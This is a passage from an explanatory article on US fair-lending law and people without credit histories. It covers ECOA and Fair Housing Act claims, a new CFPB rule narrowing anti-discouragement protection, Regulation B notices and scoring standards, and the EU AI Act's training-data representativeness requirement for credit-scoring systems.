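|---|---|---|
| A racial group, for mortgages | Under both acts | Under the Fair Housing Act only |
| A racial group, for credit cards or car loans | Under the credit act | None |
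| An age group, for any loan | Under the credit act | None |

The change therefore removes the federal claims with the strongest statistical evidence, which are those based on age. Differences by race in who has a record are fairly small among people of the same age, but 84 percent of 18- and 19-year-olds had no score in the CFPB's 2010 figures. A lender could still argue that refusing them was a business need.

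The new rule didn't change Regulation B's requirement that lenders give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The regulation's sample notice lists "no credit file" and "limited credit experience" among the reasons. Kayla would learn from either one what she lacks, but not whether the lender has any evidence that people like her fail to repay.

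### People who never apply and records nobody collects

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects applicants, and only an applicant can sue under it. Regulation B gives some protection to people who haven't applied by forbidding lenders to discourage them, on a prohibited basis, from applying. The CFPB gives the example of a sign offering credit only to people under 65, which might keep an older person from asking for a loan.

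The new rule limits this protection to words and images that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. Decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer violate the rule by themselves. The CFPB argues that the old wording discouraged lawful speech and ordinary business decisions, while opponents say that lenders can use targeted advertising to avoid whole communities. Even the old wording would have done little for Kayla. If a bank mails card offers only to people with good credit records, she gets no offer and may never learn that she could have applied.

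US fair-lending law has no general requirement that a model's training data represent the people it will judge. The closest rule is Regulation B's standard for scoring systems that consider age, which requires developers to compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who recently applied for credit. Ruth hasn't applied, so even a developer who meets this standard has no reason to include her.

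The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their training data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. An amendment has postponed this requirement until December 2, 2027. It could lead developers to look for groups missing from their samples, but even a sample with the right share of people without credit histories would contain no repayment records for them, because they have never had loans.
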